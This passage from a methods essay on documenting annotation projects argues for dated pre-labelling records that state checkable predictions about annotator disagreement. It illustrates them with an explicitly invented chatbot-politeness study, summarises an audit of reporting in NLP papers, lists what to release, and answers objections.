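Version 2 is necessary because the pilot changes the plan. The team may reword a question, abandon a prediction or add a new prediction based on the pilot results. The team can only test a new prediction in the main round, and has to write it down before that round begins. Version 2 should also set the rules for removing careless annotators, before anyone knows whose labels those rules would remove.

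The team should keep version 1 unchanged and report its failed predictions in version 2. Oortwijn and colleagues sensibly suggest that guidelines may change along the way, but that the process should start again if the task itself changes. Instead of using a public registry, a team with a private project can email each version to someone outside the team, who then holds a dated copy.

### An invented example

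This example is invented, including the opinions and numbers. A phone company is building a chatbot to answer customers in India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. The company will show English speakers a customer's message with a reply, and ask them to rate how respectful the reply is from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Version 1 on 2 March, pilot from 9 March, version 2 on 30 March, main round from 13 April |
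| Purpose | To choose the chatbot's usual tone in each country |
| Population | Adult customers in each country who write to companies in English |
| Mode | Descriptive: annotators give their own opinion |
| Bounds | 1 or 2 for replies that insult the customer; 3 to 5 for replies that thank the customer and solve the problem, if they use no name; any rating for the rest |
| Annotators | 20 per country in the pilot, and 100 different people per country in the main round |
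| Replies | 40 per person, including 5 clear cases and 10 that the team draws at random from real conversations |
| Personal data | Country of upbringing, country of residence, and how often the person writes to companies in English |

The team made three predictions in version 1.

| Prediction and reason | Expected pattern | Decision and design | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators in Nigeria and India will find first names less respectful than those in the UK, because support staff in Lagos and Mumbai report complaints about them | "Hi Grace" scores lower than "Good morning, Mrs Okoro", mainly in Nigeria and India; the countries differ little on replies without names | Capture: use matched replies that differ only in the form of address, with names from all three countries, and keep every rating | The gap between titles and first names is no larger in Nigeria or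 India than in the UK |
| "Respectful" may mean courteous or helpful | In every country, some people give courteous but useless replies a low rating | Clarify: ask "How respectful is the way the reply speaks to the customer?" and, separately, "How well does it deal with the problem?" | People rate courteous replies as highly when they are useless as when they help, and nobody's reasons mention helpfulness |
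| UK annotators will dislike "Kindly send us your bill", because British colleagues associate "kindly" with being told off | "Kindly" scores at least 1 point lower than "please" in the UK, with no drop elsewhere | Capture: use matched replies that differ only in this word | The drop in the UK is clearly smaller than 1 point |

Annotators also explained their ratings in the pilot. To test the suspected confusion, the team first asked everyone the original question about six extra replies, then the two separate questions about the other 40. The results led to version 2.

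| Subject | Pilot result | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First names | Titles scored higher by 0.9 points in Nigeria, 0.4 in India and 0.1 in the UK | Keep the prediction for both Nigeria and India |
| Meaning of "respectful" | 23 of 60 people marked down useless replies under the original question, and 5 did under the new one | Keep the two questions and add an example of a courteous but useless reply |
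| "Kindly" | It scored 0.1 points lower than "please" in the UK | Drop the prediction and report that it failed |
| Scripted apologies (a surprise) | Nine people, from all three countries, mentioned having worked in call centres; eight of them rated "We apologise for any inconvenience" 1 or 2, while most other people gave it 4 | New prediction: people who have worked in call centres will rate such apologies at least 1 point lower. Capture: add an optional question about this work after the labelling |

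The team could reject its prediction about "kindly" even with only 20 annotators in the UK. If the difference between a person's two average ratings has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the margin of error for 20 people is about 0.4. The drop of 0.1 points is therefore compatible with a true drop of up to 0.5, but not with the 1 point the team predicted. If the team had written only that British people "may react badly" to the word, it could have counted the 0.1-point drop as a success.

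The result for India is less clear. With the same standard deviation, the margin of error for comparing two countries is about 0.6 points. The gap between titles and first names was 0.8 points larger in Nigeria than in the UK, which is unlikely to be chance, but only 0.3 points larger in India. With 100 people per country, the margin falls to about 0.25, so the main round should detect the difference for India if it really is 0.3 points.

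The unexpected result needs to be treated with more caution, because the team knew who had worked in a call centre only when people mentioned it, and those who hate scripted apologies had a reason to. Others may have done the same work, felt no irritation and not mentioned it. In the main round, the team therefore asks everyone whether they have worked in a call centre.

### How much teams report now

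The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues shows how often published papers include the details that such a record would preserve. It covers 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published in one journal and at major language technology conferences. Percentages are shares of tasks because one paper can contain several.

| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
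| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Labelling guidelines, released in usable form | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

A reader can therefore usually find out where the annotators came from, but not whether they could read the language well or what instructions they followed. Reporting was not systematically better overall for tasks on subjective topics such as hate speech. It was less complete for tasks that evaluated a model's output than for tasks that created a dataset.

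The share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025. But only 0.6% of the later tasks handled disagreement by keeping the distribution of labels, while 12.0% used a majority vote.

In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators, among other things. To see whether it helped, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task:

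score = details reported / details that apply to the task

The average score had been rising steadily before 2022, then rose modestly and kept improving at a slower rate. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate gain. They could not compare similar conferences with and without it, so they can't rule out a smaller or slower effect. The checklist may also have formalised habits that were already spreading, since another major conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021.

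Some of the audit's percentages are less precise than they look. The language model that extracted the details matched the final human answers about as well as two people matched each other, but people often disagreed about whether a paper had released usable guidelines (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33). The training figure counts only papers that report some training, so it doesn't distinguish papers that report giving none from papers that don't mention training. The researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation, so reporting may be worse in other papers. None of the 26 categories covers predictions of disagreement, so the audit doesn't show how many teams make them.

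### What to release afterwards

The finished dataset should come with enough information for a stranger to check the predictions:

- Both versions of the record, with the outcome of every prediction.
- Each annotator's individual labels, under an anonymous identifier.
- The exact instructions and screens, and the order in which each person saw the items.
- The selection rules, including quotas, screening questions and pass marks.
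- The filtering rules, with the number of people or labels they removed from each group.
- The number of items that each annotator labelled.
- For any labels from an AI model, the exact version, prompts and settings.

Percentages can't replace individual labels, because they don't show whether the same people objected to several posts. Öhman and colleagues recommend recording who gave which label, even when a team needs a combined label to train a model.

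Filtering rules need similar detail, because a reader can't judge a rule described only as "we removed low-quality responses". Harvey and colleagues point out that a team has to choose a measure of quality and a threshold, and decide whether to discard an item or everything from one annotator. In Díaz and colleagues' invented project, the team discards any batch of 40 tweets in which the annotator fails at least two of five checks, which removes 12% of the data.

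Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit found the number of items per annotator stated for only 25.2% of tasks from 2022–2025. Readers can sometimes calculate an average, but an average would not show whether a few people produced most of the labels, so the team should release the count for each annotator.

### Objections

Gebru and colleagues accept that documentation will always take time, and expect teams to do it only if it fits into their existing work. McMillan-Major and Bender reply that drafting early may save time overall. This is plausible, but they don't measure whether it does.

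Whether a record is worth writing depends on the size of the project. In Díaz and colleagues' example, annotators earn $6.25 for 40 tweets. At that rate, five labels for each of 20,000 tweets cost $15,625, and the team might have to pay again if it discovered too late that annotators had misread the question. For 300 tweets, the same number of labels per tweet would cost about $234, less than a long record would. A small team could write half a page with its two most important predictions.

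A company may also worry about putting its expectations in writing. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can create legal risks or reveal proprietary information. A record predicting that certain replies will offend people in one country would be awkward if the company then used those replies there. Keeping the full record private and publishing a summary doesn't remove this risk, but the risk is a poor reason to avoid finding out where annotators are likely to disagree.

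The privacy objection is harder to answer because the advice conflicts. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographic information for the whole dataset rather than attaching it to individuals, but anyone checking a predicted difference between groups needs to know which group each label came from. The record helps because it limits what the team collects. In the invented example, the released file needs only each person's country and whether they have worked in a call centre, which makes six groups. The team should merge any group that contains only a few people, and tell annotators before they start what it will publish. If even broad categories could put someone in danger, the team should release only totals and accept that outsiders can't check the prediction. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not push researchers to collect sensitive data that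 is unnecessary or unsafe.

Any form can become a box-ticking exercise. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were grouped in their own section. The researchers moved these questions to the relevant stages of the work and reworded others to discourage yes-or-no answers. They report that researchers and companies adopted datasheets, but not whether the resulting data was better, and the 2022 checklist offers little encouragement. A prediction is harder to fake than a ticked box because it can be checked against the labels. However, a team that only wants to fill in the form can still write predictions too vague to be proved wrong.

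One objection is that predictions may bias the people who make them. A team that expects Nigerian annotators to dislike first names may choose replies that make the difference look large, or read ambiguous explanations as support for the prediction. If annotators learn of the prediction, some may give the answers they think the team wants.

The team can reduce this bias by keeping the record from annotators until they finish, hiding each annotator's country from whoever reads the explanations, and including replies on which it expects no difference. The ten random replies in the invented example could also reveal disagreements the team didn't expect. Some bias remains because the team still chose the question and most of the replies. But a team without a record also has expectations, and outsiders can't see how those expectations shaped the work.

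### How a reviewer can spot a weak record

McMillan-Major and Bender recommend a mock interview, in which someone outside the project turns each part of the documentation into a question. A reviewer can test a pre-labelling record similarly. For each prediction, the reviewer tries to sketch a set of labels that would prove it wrong, without looking at the pilot results, and then looks in the record for what the team would do if it received those labels. The entry is weak if the reviewer can't sketch such labels or can't find the team's planned response.

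An entry might read, "Cultural background may influence perceptions of respect, so we will recruit a diverse group." No set of ratings could contradict this prediction, because "may" allows any result. Almost any group of annotators could count as diverse. Without the prediction, the team would recruit the same people and ask them the same question.

The reviewer should then compare the dates of both versions with the dates of the labels, and check that the released data contains what the team said it would collect. The reviewer should also look more closely at a record in which every prediction came true. If a team makes ten independent predictions and each has an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 11% of the time. The team may have been lucky, but it may also have predicted only the obvious or left out its failures.
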